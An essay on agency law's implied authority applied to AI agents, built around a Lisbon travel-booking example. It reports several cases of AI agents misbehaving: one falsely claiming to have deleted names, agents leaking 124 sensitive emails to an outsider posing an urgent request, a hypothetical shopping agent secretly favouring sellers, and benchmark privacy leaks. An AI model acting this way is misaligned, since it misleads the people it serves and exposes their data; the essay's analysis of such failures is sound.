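# Implied authority and its revocation: what an autonomous agent may do on a principal's behalf

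## What is authority, and can software have it?

Agency law governs people who act for others. It calls the person who delegates a task the principal, the person who carries it out the agent, and anyone the agent deals with, such as a merchant or a bank, a third party. Authority is what the agent may do on the principal's behalf. No principal spells out everything, so the agent has to infer some of that authority from the task and its circumstances. Lawyers call the inferred part implied authority. Disputes over it are usually about how far the agent may infer, and whether the principal can revoke some or all of the authority by telling the agent it has ended.

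Common-law courts developed the core of these rules in the nineteenth century, with human agents in mind. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions through tools such as a web browser or an email account. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article on what agency law can contribute to controlling such programs, describes how Operator ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser. A person who gives a task to such a program leaves as much unsaid as one who gives it to a human assistant.

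### The kinds of authority

American courts take many of their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential but non-binding summary of judge-made law. Section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), describes agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first. It arises when the principal "manifests assent" to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. A manifestation is any word or conduct that shows what the principal wants. Much depends on who receives it, as the examples below show.

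| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | The principal states the permission to the agent. | An owner tells a broker to sell her car for $8,000. |
| Implied authority | The agent reasonably infers the permission from the task and its circumstances. | The broker lets a buyer take the car for a test drive. |
| Apparent authority | A third party reasonably believes, because of the principal's own conduct, that the agent has permission. | A firm gives a clerk the title of purchasing manager and privately caps her orders at $5,000. A supplier who knows only the title accepts an order for $7,000. |
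| Ratification | The principal approves, after the event, an act for which the agent had no authority. | An assistant orders a desk unasked, and the employer keeps it and pays. |

Actual authority, which may be express or implied, depends on what the principal showed the agent, while apparent authority depends on what the principal showed the outsider.

The purchasing manager committed her firm to the $7,000 order although she had no permission to place it. Authority in the strict sense is permission, while the ability to bind the principal is a legal power. An agent can have the power without the permission, and apparent authority can even outlast a revocation if the third party has not heard about it. This distinction determines who bears the loss. The supplier can hold the firm to the contract, and the firm may have a claim against the manager for exceeding her instructions.

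Being technically able to do something is different from having authority to do it. An assistant with a key to the safe can empty it, but nobody takes the key for permission to do so. Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt quotes, made the general point that the purposes for which a fiduciary may use a delegated power are narrower than those for which he is able to use it. This difference is easy to overlook with software, because engineers also speak of "authorising" a program when they issue it a token, a digital credential that lets it act within stated permissions, usually for a limited time. A token that lets a program read, send and delete email is no evidence that the mailbox's owner wants anything deleted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about the protocols that now connect AI agents to tools and to one another.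 These protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

### One rule with two tests in it

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in the online law textbook *Agency* (Open Casebook, 2025), defines the scope of actual authority. Subsection (1) covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In the textbook's example, a principal sends a driver across the country with a package, and the driver may buy petrol on the principal's account because the delivery requires it. By the same reasoning, an auctioneer may accept bids, but a delivery driver may not sell a house.

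Under subsection (2), if the agent knows what the principal means by their words and conduct, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position "would interpret the manifestations in light of the context", including the circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's fiduciary duty.

The rule therefore contains two tests. Under the purpose test in subsection (1), implied authority covers what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objective. Under the context test in subsection (2), it covers what a reasonable agent would think permitted given custom, position, past dealings or setting. Subsection (3) connects the tests by requiring the agent's understanding of the objectives to fit what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances creating the agency. An agent therefore needs some context before it can identify the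 purpose. The section does not expressly rank the tests for cases where an act plainly serves the objective but a reasonable agent, looking at the setting, would not do it.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says that it is urgent and must reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive option, given the urgency, the lack of direction and the ready access to FedEx. If the cheaper services would also have arrived in time, the objective alone does not make the $150 necessary, but the circumstances of the request make the choice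 reasonable. If the assistant paid out of her own pocket and acted within her authority, the employer has to reimburse her.

### Why software fits awkwardly

All of this assumes that the agent is a person. Section 1.04(5) of the Restatement limits that word to individuals and entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Powell, writing on the legal status of autonomous systems, concludes that only a person in this sense can be a principal or an agent. Under an official comment to § 1.04, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, is dated July 2026 and still begins its definition of an agent with "a person". In a textbook on agency, Kleinberger (2011) calls "electronic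 agent", a term from a uniform act on computer transactions, oxymoronic.

The Restatement's comment is open to question. Kolt points out that it is qualified by the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, omitting earlier scholarship that disagreed. But the difficulty is substantive, because agency rests on consent and software cannot consent. Desai and Riedl add that the law deters misconduct by human agents through the threat of lost pay, damages and punishment, none of which can deter a program.

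Three readings of what an AI agent is, legally, compete for the space this leaves.

The view nearest to the Restatement treats software as a tool. The user acts through the program as she might through a fax machine, and the program has no authority of its own because it is not a person. Desai and Riedl hold this view, partly because they fear that treating software as a legal agent would let companies escape responsibility for their own mistakes. Air Canada attempted such a defence after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could claim a discount. When the airline refused to pay and the customer complained to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the defence. The tool view makes clear who is responsible in such a case, but it gives little help in deciding what the program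 may do on the user's behalf. A fax machine sends the page it is given, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps, some of which the user may not have wanted.

A second group of scholars would therefore treat sufficiently capable software as an agent, or very like one. An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM argues that this status would give programs few rights and would mainly protect the people who use and deal with them, because a developed body of law would then apply. Matthew Scherer, also in Kolt's survey of the debate, notes that agency law already expects agents to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to depart from instructions. Anthony Bellia objected that the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Simon Chesterman's objection is harder to answer. He argues that because a principal is not liable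 for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, the doctrine would release the user from liability just when the software goes out of control, and would leave the injured party with a claim against a program that owns nothing.

The remaining candidate is the provider, the company that builds or runs the AI agent. A company is a legal person and can be sued, and courts have begun to consider whether a provider can be an agent in law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California in July 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as an employer's agent. Consumer products are a harder case. Desai and Riedl expect providers to offer AI agents under terms of service that disclaim perfect operation, and such terms fall short of the assent to a principal's control that § 1.01 requires. The provider may also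 have divided loyalties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent with a hidden instruction to prefer certain sellers even when others charge less. Such a program works at least partly for the company that deployed it. This would be a breach of loyalty if the provider is the user's agent, but agency law does not prohibit it if the provider is merely selling her a service.

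### Is the analogy worth keeping?

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" without settling which reading is right. He justifies this by arguing that human and AI agents raise closely matching problems. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to trade, whom to sell to or by what methods, so any agent given it must exercise discretion. Agency law has long limited such discretion without abolishing it. An agent must interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, and always act loyally, so the principal need not anticipate every ambiguity an agent might exploit. Kolt expects the law to fall short in enforcement, because payment and penalties may not influence a program and monitoring may not keep up with its speed.

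Desai and Riedl treat the doctrine as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers satisfy by their own methods. They are more hopeful than Kolt about control, because a purchase cannot go through unless the seller's system accepts it, and the interfaces between programs can set limits that a human agent could ignore. They also think developers can make software report to its principal with less room to disobey than a person has. They find no counterpart in computer science to the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to train software to be loyal.

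Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the analogy fails at each stage. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behavior is shaped by the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the application and the user, who has no contract with most of the others. The agents also fall short of the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and there is no good way to hold anyone accountable when they do. Some of the evidence in the paper counts directly against Desai and Riedl's confidence in reporting. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a stored file and still held them in its working session. A log that records the agent's actions from outside would avoid that problem, so it is better evidence than the agent's own account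 of what it did.

Most of these objections concern who owes duties and who pays. Section 2.02 can still be used to determine what a user permitted, because her instruction had a meaning however the law classifies the software. Under the tool reading, the standard separates the use she intended from a malfunction, and under the provider reading, it defines what the company may do with her accounts. One objection does apply to the standard itself, which assumes that the agent can tell the principal's manifestations from other people's words. An agent that cannot do this cannot safely apply either test, and a language model processes all the text it receives in the same way. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent.

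Conclusions drawn from § 2.02 are also limited to the United States and, with adjustments, other common-law countries. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, observes that this literature relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

### The Lisbon booking

The tests are easier to compare using one example. A user has given an AI agent access to her email, calendar, airline account and a stored payment card. Her only instruction is "Book flights and a hotel for the Lisbon conference, 12–14 May, for at most $1,500."

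She is the principal. The software takes the agent's place, and its provider runs the service and writes standing instructions she does not see. The airline, the hotel and the card issuer are third parties, and some may have their own rules about automated visitors, like those at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. She expressly authorized the purchase of flights and a hotel room for a named event, on stated dates, under a price ceiling. She did not say whether the agent may search her old emails for the conference venue, fly her out on the evening of the 11th, move a meeting that clashes with the flight, spend her airline miles or accept a fare that she cannot cancel. The access she has granted makes all of these technically possible.

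## How far does authority reach if purpose defines it?

The Lisbon user told her agent what to book and how much it could spend, but she said nothing about luggage, refunds or how to find the venue. Under the purpose test, the agent fills these gaps by working out what the booking is for and what that purpose requires. It has authority to do anything necessary or incidental to that purpose, but nothing else unless the user has permitted it in some other way.

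### Applying the test

The agent first identifies the objective, here getting the user to the conference on 12–14 May and housing her there for no more than $1,500. It then lists possible means, such as searching her inbox for the venue, comparing fares, choosing a hotel and paying with the stored card, and keeps only those that are necessary or incidental to the objective. Under § 2.02 of the Restatement, the agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands when it decides how to act, so hindsight is irrelevant. If the organisers cancel the conference an hour after the agent pays for the flights, the agent still had authority to buy them. If it had already read the cancellation notice, it probably did not, even though her instruction still literally covered the purchase.

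"Necessary" has to refer to kinds of step rather than particular steps. If any of six flights would get the user to the conference, no single one is indispensable, so an agent limited to strictly indispensable steps could not buy any of them. But she cannot attend without some flight, so the agent may buy one. It also needs to know where the conference is before it can choose a hotel, so it may search her inbox for the address if it cannot find it elsewhere, but it does not need to read the rest of her correspondence.

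An incidental act is one that ordinarily goes with the task, though the agent could reach the objective without it. An auctioneer's acceptance of bids is incidental because auctioneers typically sell that way. The Open Casebook textbook also illustrates the outer limits. A mechanic who agrees to repair someone's brakes needs no separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the job does not entitle him to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. The delivery driver likewise may not buy a gaming system.

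Suppose the airline charges $60 for a checked bag. For a three-day trip on a fare that includes a cabin bag, the checked bag is not necessary. Whether it is incidental depends on what the user has to carry. If her calendar entry mentions a poster and demonstration equipment, adding the bag is an ordinary part of booking that flight. If nothing suggests she is bringing more than a change of clothes, the agent should leave it out, especially since she can usually add one later.

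Whether the agent may book a non-refundable fare depends on the prices. Suppose non-refundable flights cost $780, refundable ones $1,050 and the hotel $540. With the hotel, the refundable flights come to $1,590, which is over her limit, and the non-refundable ones come to $1,320. The non-refundable fare is then necessary to get her to Lisbon within the budget. If the refundable flights cost $800 instead, both options fit the budget, and the agent cannot choose between them from her purpose alone. A reasonable agent would probably spend the extra $20 to protect her from losing $780, but it needs to know something about her plans to judge whether she would want that.

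### Two codes, two versions

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules from an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, define an agent's authority almost entirely by purpose. Article 2.2.2 gives an agent authority for "all acts necessary in the circumstances to achieve the purposes" of the grant. The official comment in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2* adds that the principal may provide otherwise, and gives the example of a shipmaster who has to carry a cargo to another country within ten days. With three days of sailing left, damage forces the ship into the nearest port for repairs. The master may unload the cargo and send it on with another ship, although the owner never mentioned this. If the owner had set no deadline, waiting for the repairs might have served the purpose just as well, and it would be harder to call the second ship necessary.

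The article's wording is narrower than the Restatement's because it omits the word "incidental". The difference may be small in practice, since the same comment allows the manager of an apartment building to sign short-term leases, which would probably count as incidental under the Restatement.

Under Article 1155 of the French Civil Code, in the English translation published by the French Ministry of Justice, a grant of authority in general terms covers only "acts of conservation or management", while a specific grant covers the acts it names and any accessory ones. The French wording, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code*, is "actes conservatoires et d'administration", meaning the upkeep and routine administration of someone's affairs. Article 1988 of the original code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), similarly confined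 a general mandate to acts of administration and required an express one for selling or mortgaging. Someone with general charge of a house could have the roof patched but needed an express mandate to sell the house.

Article 1155 is only partly a purpose test, because it ties accessory acts to the act the principal authorised and does not mention the principal's objective. For a specific instruction such as the Lisbon booking, the two approaches will mostly give the same result, since paying the airport taxes is accessory to buying the ticket and necessary for the trip. They differ when the instruction is vague. Under UNIDROIT's comment, a broader mandate brings broader authority, whereas under the French rule an agent with a general mandate must keep to routine matters. The French default would suit a user who tells an AI agent to "look after my finances", because the agent could pay her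 electricity bill but could not sell her flat.

### Incomplete instructions in law and computer science

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with a problem that computer scientists call incomplete objective specification. An AI system pursues an objective set by its developer, its user or both. The real world is too complicated for anyone to write down every constraint, so the system may do something harmful that the objective didn't rule out. A principal's instructions to a human agent have similar gaps, which the law fills with what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. Computer scientists try to fill the gaps in an AI system's objective through value alignment, which means getting the system to follow human values even in situations the objective doesn't cover.

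Riedl and Desai add a price limit to the overnight delivery example described earlier. The principal allows up to $100 and wants the document to arrive by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. Riedl and Desai think an agent who picks UPS would probably be acting within its authority, because the mail has had recent problems and the price is still under the limit. So the purpose test does not require an agent to choose the cheapest adequate means. If the agent spends $150 and the extra is found to exceed its authority, it has to pay the $50 difference itself.

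Under the legal purpose test, an agent whose principal has not addressed an action may take it only if the task requires or ordinarily involves it. A program that simply maximises a score, by contrast, will use any means that raises the score unless its objective excludes it.

Training narrows this gap, because models that follow instructions well are also better at inferring what a request leaves unstated. But Riedl and Desai point out that alignment training has concentrated on harms such as bomb-making instructions and defamation, and an agent can still misjudge an ordinary purchase. They cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They suggest that a request for groceries might imply "at the best cost", but that just after an outbreak of bird flu the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food. The same purpose may therefore call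 for different purchases as circumstances change.

### Shared passwords and a house key

Purpose can also determine whether someone may enter an account at all. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking statute, punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, but it is unclear how this applies when a user shares her password. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) proposes an agency test, under which a person using a shared password has authorisation only while acting as the account holder's agent.

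Kerr once gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account and asked her to collect his students' assignments from it. She had authorisation because she was doing what he had asked. Brian Rich, the defendant in a criminal case, paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for the customer's login and used it to get financial information without paying LendingTree. The login was valid, but Rich used it for his own gain, so Kerr treats him like someone who guessed or stole it.

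The test gives the delegate narrower rights than the account holder. Kerr reasons that a website that requires a login has chosen whom to admit, and that this choice would have no effect if each customer could pass on access to anyone for any reason. So he uses the relationship between principal and agent to answer a question about the user and the website. Ten years later, in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) proposed the same test for *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the delegate is an AI company.

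Kerr supports the test with an Oregon case, *Douglas v. Humble Oil & Refining Company* (1968). In his summary, a business owner gave an employee a house key so that he could feed the family's pets, the employee later used it to enter for a different reason, and the court held that this was a trespass. But the holding in Justice Goodwin's opinion was about the entry of a Humble supervisor called Preston. Douglas ran a service station and had fallen behind in his account with Humble. While he was away, Preston asked the employee to let him into the house, and the employee unlocked the door. Preston left with an adding machine, business records and some of Douglas's own papers. Humble argued that the employee's consent made the entry lawful. The court rejected this because Douglas had allowed the employee to use the key only for feeding the pets, and it held that a jury could find Preston's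 entry to be a trespass. The court said only that the employee "may also have been" a trespasser.

The case therefore decides less about the keyholder than Kerr's summary implies, but it supports a limit based on purpose. The employee could not give valid consent because he was permitted to use the key only for the pets. The actual facts may be closer to the problems of AI agents than Kerr's version. An outsider can ask an agent with access to a mailbox to hand over its contents, as happened with the 124 emails that Cheong and colleagues describe. If sharing the emails is not part of the agent's task, the agent's consent does not entitle the outsider to them.

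### Narrow and broad descriptions of the objective

This assumes that the objective has one correct description, but it often has several. The Lisbon user wants flights and a hotel so that she can attend a conference, and she presumably wants to attend to advance her work. On the narrowest description, the agent books her travel and stops. If the objective is attendance, it might also pay the registration fee, and if the objective is her career, it might hire a speaking coach. An agent that could choose the description after acting could justify almost anything.

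Subsection (3) of § 2.02 removes that choice by requiring the agent to understand the objective as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. The speaking coach clearly fails this test. In a harder problem from the Open Casebook, Anne's relatives authorise her to settle a lawsuit with Tim, who cuts timber on the family's land under a lease, and the question is whether she may transfer the land to him. Authority to settle should not by itself allow this, even though it would end the lawsuit, because a reasonable agent would know that relatives who ask someone to settle with a tenant would not normally expect to lose the property.

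The registration fee is still a difficult case, because attending the conference is plainly why the user wants to travel. One solution is to use the narrow description to decide which tasks the agent may take on, and the broader one to decide how it carries them out. Knowing about the conference, the agent should avoid a flight that lands after the closing session, but that knowledge would not permit it to register her. The French rule comes close to this, since an accessory act has to attach to something the principal authorised. The drawback is that an agent that notices she has not registered can only tell her. If registration closes in an hour and she does not answer, she may have flights to a conference she cannot attend.

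Some permissions have no definite purpose. Kerr imagines Ann giving Bob her Netflix password and telling him to feel free to use the account. He concedes that such a general permission may be broad or even limitless, in which case the agency test would exclude little. A default like the one in article 1155 would help in such cases, as would evidence of what Ann and Bob had done before.

### Does a purpose justify any effective means?

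Riedl and Desai repeat a hypothetical from Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, in which a student asks an AI agent how to avoid a boring lecture and the agent calls in a bomb threat. The threat would probably work, but it would be unauthorised, because a principal cannot give an agent authority to break the law and because the threat is hardly necessary when the student could stay at home. Under *General agent*, an entry in Trans-Lex's collection of transnational commercial law principles, an agent with general authority to run a business may do "every lawful thing necessary or usually incidental" to it, so an act is not authorised merely because it would be effective.

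The test is less reliable when the only means left is improper. Suppose fares rise until the agent can stay under $1,500 only by claiming a student discount to which the user is not entitled. The false claim is now necessary in the ordinary sense, but a rule that permits necessary acts assumes that the principal would rather have the task done by those means than not done. That assumption is safe for the cargo owner and the second ship but not here, so the agent should report that it cannot make the booking within her limits.

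Lawful means can be just as unwelcome. The agent might bring the trip within budget by cancelling the user's family holiday and using the airline credit for the flight to Lisbon. The objective does not rule this out, and if fares are high enough, there may be no other way to meet it. But the requirement of reasonable understanding excludes it, because no sensible assistant would cancel one of her trips to pay for another without asking. To recognise that, the agent has to consider interests of hers that have nothing to do with the conference.

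A necessary act can also have legal effects that the task does not require. In another of the textbook's problems, a photographer authorises her business manager to endorse and deposit cheques. A notice on the back of one cheque states that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine that issued it. The manager cannot deposit the cheque without endorsing it, but she understands her authority to cover only endorsing and depositing. Because § 2.02 ties actual authority to the agent's reasonable understanding, the release should fall outside her authority. An AI agent faces a similar problem when it cannot pay on a checkout page without ticking a box that gives up the user's right to sue.

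### What outsiders cannot see

The hotel in Lisbon receives a name, a card number and a request for a room. It does not know about the $1,500 limit or the reason for the trip. If its contract depended on the user's private purpose, it would have to investigate every guest. This problem is especially serious for the UNIDROIT rule, because that part of the Principles governs only relations with third parties. It leaves the duties between principal and agent to their agreement and the applicable law.

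Purpose should define the agent's permission, and other rules should protect outsiders. UNIDROIT gives the example of an agent who buys more grain than the principal allowed, at a higher price. The contract does not bind the principal unless the agent had apparent authority, which article 2.2.5 recognises. For example, a branch manager who hires a builder to redecorate can bind the company without actual authority, because branch managers can normally make such contracts. If the agent had no apparent authority, article 2.2.6 requires the agent to put the outsider in the position they would have been in had the agent been authorised, unless the outsider knew or should have known that the agent was not. That remedy is of little use against software, which has no assets, so the hotel would need a claim against the user or the provider.

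Article 1158 of the French Civil Code also lets a third party who doubts the authority of a representative appointed by contract write to the principal for confirmation and set a reasonable deadline for a reply. If the letter says so, silence counts as confirmation. A hotel might do this for a block booking of forty rooms, but it is unlikely to do so for one room that a program books in seconds. Email would be faster, but an AI agent that manages the user's inbox could answer the hotel's question itself. It could also file the question where she never sees it, and her silence would then confirm the agent's authority.

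Kerr's test has the same weakness, because a valid password does not show whether the visitor is acting for the account holder. He relies on the statute's intent requirement to protect honest delegates. On his reading, a person commits the crime only if they know of, or hope for, the facts that put their access outside the account holder's permission. Kerr noted in 2016 that courts had not settled this point. Even if courts adopt his reading, it would not help a website distinguish visitors acting within the account holder's permission from those exceeding it.

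In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a 2026 commentary that builds on Kerr's test, Wu would put the burden of proof on the website. Courts would presume that a provider whose AI agent is carrying out a user's task shares the user's authorisation, unless the website shows that a particular access served the provider's own ends. Wu answers the objection that the website never sees the user's instruction by arguing that it can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But a fare search for the Lisbon user can look exactly like one the provider runs to build its own price database, and the provider holds the records that would distinguish them. Wu's presumption therefore depends heavily on discovery, which happens long after the access and only if the website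 sues.

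## How far does authority reach if context defines it?

Under the context test, an agent may do what a reasonable person in its place would think the principal permits, given how people normally do such work and how this principal and agent have worked together before. These facts are often easier to check than the principal's purpose, which outsiders rarely see and even the agent may describe too broadly or too narrowly. The agent's authority over the Lisbon booking therefore depends less on what the trip requires than on what people who book travel for others usually do and what this user has let her agent do so far.

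In *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corporation, Inc.* (1995), the Arkansas Court of Appeals took its version of the test from the Restatement (Second) of Agency, the 1958 predecessor of the current Restatement. Under that version, the relevant circumstances include the parties' business relations and what the agent knows of the principal's objectives, so purpose is one of several considerations.

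### Position, custom, past dealings and silence

A company that appoints a managing director implicitly lets him do whatever managing directors usually do. Position also implies limits. For example, a bookkeeper who is allowed to sign for deliveries is not allowed to hire staff.

Trade custom affects how an agent may carry out a job. In an 1889 case before the Missouri Court of Appeals, a supplier wanted a club to pay for food that a man named Liss had ordered. The supplier offered to prove that club caterers in St. Louis customarily bought food for their clubs, but the trial court excluded the evidence. According to a passage in the case report, evidence of custom can be used to interpret powers that the principal actually gave, but not to enlarge them. Someone employed to sell goods may sell on credit if that is usual in the trade, and otherwise only for cash. Hotels commonly take a card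 number to hold a room, so the Lisbon user's agent may give the hotel hers. If she had asked only for flights, the same custom would not allow the agent to book a hotel.

Past dealings show what a particular principal accepts. In the 1967 British case *Garnac Grain Co Inc v HMF Faure and Fairclough*, Lord Pearson said that courts look mainly at what the parties said and did when the alleged agency began, but that earlier words and conduct may be evidence of a course of dealing.

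The reach of such evidence can be unclear. Hot Stuff's in-house promoter, Benny Turner, regularly charged tickets and advertisements for a restaurant to the company's account at a print shop. The largest order was $140. In August 1992 he ordered $23,000 worth of programmes for a festival and asked to put them on "our account". Hot Stuff refused to pay, but the Arkansas Court of Appeals upheld a finding that Turner had acted within his authority, because that finding was not clearly wrong. Judge Robbins disagreed on this point because Turner's earlier orders had all been small and for the restaurant. He would have held Hot Stuff liable only because its chief executive learned of the charge and still decided to keep and sell the programmes, which amounted to ratification. Robbins has the better argument on actual authority. A series of small restaurant orders is evidence of permission for similar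 orders, but only weak evidence of permission for a festival order more than a hundred times as large.

Under the rule the Arkansas court quoted, a principal's silence indicates authority if she knows what the agent is doing, lets it continue, and has already given permission that might reasonably include the conduct. Silence can therefore settle whether a travel assistant may choose seats, but it would not authorize the assistant to manage her investments.

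### Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead

The leading English case on silence went further, because the court found that the agent had authority beyond what his office included. Richards was the chairman of a company called Brayhead and also acted as its managing director, though he was never formally appointed to that role. Lord Suirdale, whose family name was Hely-Hutchinson, ran Perdio, a struggling electronics company that Brayhead was considering taking over. Richards promised on Brayhead's behalf that if Suirdale put money into Perdio, Brayhead would guarantee repayment and cover his losses. Perdio went into liquidation, Suirdale sued, and Brayhead argued that Richards had no authority to make the promises.

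The trial judge found that Richards had apparent authority. In the Court of Appeal judgment, reported in 1968, Lord Denning held that he had actual authority. Nobody had expressly authorised the promises, and a chairman could not make them without the board's approval. But Richards took the final decision on any financial matter, and he often committed Brayhead to contracts and told the board afterwards. The directors had accepted this for many months. Lord Denning inferred from their conduct that Richards had authority to make contracts of this kind.

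This was actual authority because it arose from the board's conduct toward Richards. Each time he reported a finished deal and the directors raised no objection, they gave him reason to think he could do the same again. Whether Suirdale knew about those earlier deals was irrelevant.

In *Cambridge Gulf Holdings NL v CLC Corporation* (1998), the Federal Court of Australia followed this reasoning. Conway was executive chairman of a company that held about 32 million shares in a diamond explorer. In May 1994 a buyer dropped out of a share issue by the explorer, and Conway urgently needed someone to take two million shares at $2 each. To induce a new subscriber to take them, he promised it 10 million of his company's own shares by telephone. The company never delivered the promised shares and denied that he had authority.

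The court held that Conway had implied actual authority. The board met rarely, sometimes seven months apart, and did not in practice run the company. Conway had previously made large contracts and reported them afterwards, but the judges accepted that those contracts were part of the exploration business and differed in character from this promise. They relied more on the company secretary's evidence that Conway managed the company and was in charge of negotiating the inducement. When he reported the promise to the board a few days later, no director disputed his authority, and the court treated their silence as further evidence that he already had it.

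An AI agent could acquire authority in this way. Suppose it has moved three of the user's meetings to fit her flights and told her each time, and she has read the messages without objecting. It can then reasonably infer that it may move a similar meeting that clashes with her flight to Lisbon. The inference depends on her knowledge, just as Richards's authority depended on Brayhead's directors knowing how he worked. A user who never opens her agent's activity log has not acquiesced in anything it records. If an agent takes hundreds of small steps a day, it may report more than she can read, and her silence is then weaker evidence of acquiescence.

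### The custom of the front door

Custom can create permission even between strangers. In 2006 two Florida detectives took a drug-sniffing dog onto Joelis Jardines's porch after an unverified tip that someone was growing marijuana in the house. The dog signalled at the front door, and the police used this to obtain a search warrant. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether bringing the dog was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The porch counted as part of the home, so the answer depended on whether the detectives had permission to do what they did there. Jardines had said nothing, so any permission had to come from custom.

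Justice Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, agreed that custom gives visitors, including police officers, an implied licence to walk up the front path, knock and wait briefly. They must then leave unless the occupant invites them to stay. But the licence did not cover exploring the porch with a trained dog, because nobody customarily invites strangers to do that and a licence "is limited not only to a particular area but also to a specific purpose". The majority held that the detectives had carried out a search.

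The majority inferred the detectives' purpose from their behaviour. An officer who knocks hoping to learn something from a conversation stays within the licence, since any visitor may try to speak to the occupant, but a visitor who searches the front path with a metal detector exceeds it. *Florida v. Jardines*, the UNC School of Government's commentary on the ruling, describes Justice Alito's dissent. He thought visitors could use the path and stay briefly whatever their purpose, and he saw no difference between the detectives' visit and one in which officers knock and ask questions to gather evidence.

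The licence in *Jardines* lets someone approach a house rather than act on the householder's behalf, so the case is not about agency. It is still useful here because the majority treated purpose as part of the custom. Similarly, colleagues who share calendars let one another look for a free hour. An AI agent that copies two years of entries uses the same access for a purpose the custom does not cover.

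### Contextual integrity

Much of an AI agent's work is moving information between people and programs. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) developed a theory of when this is appropriate. According to the theory, people protect privacy by gathering and sharing information in ways that fit the norms of the setting. Landlords expect prospective tenants to disclose their finances, for example, but a landlord who told the neighbours would breach the norms under which he received the information.

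*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions of transfer, called the transmission principle. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper. The Lisbon user's agent may send her passport number to the airline if the airline needs it for the flight, but would normally have no reason to send it to the conference organisers. Nissenbaum also acknowledges that she had underemphasised the aims and values of each setting, which she now regards as its essence. The purpose of healthcare, for instance, helps explain why a patient tells a doctor things she would not tell her employer.

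These norms do not by themselves determine what the agent is authorised to do, since the user may tell it to send the organisers her own medical history, however unusual that would be. Without instructions, the agent should assume she wants information shared in the usual way. Her mailbox also contains information that other people shared in confidence, and her permission alone does not make it proper to pass that on.

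### How AI agents do in tests

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each request had a specified recipient, items the agent had to share and items it had to withhold, and the agent could see both sets. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. Agents that were better at sharing the required items did not necessarily leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

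In that test the agents read the applications' contents as text. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when it had to operate the applications itself, leaking in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced any output. In one of those runs, the user said Nora wanted a status update and asked the agent to send her what remained on the to-do list. The agent sent all 12 items, including a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. None had been ticked off, so the agent followed the request literally, but a sensible assistant would have realised that household errands didn't belong in a status update.

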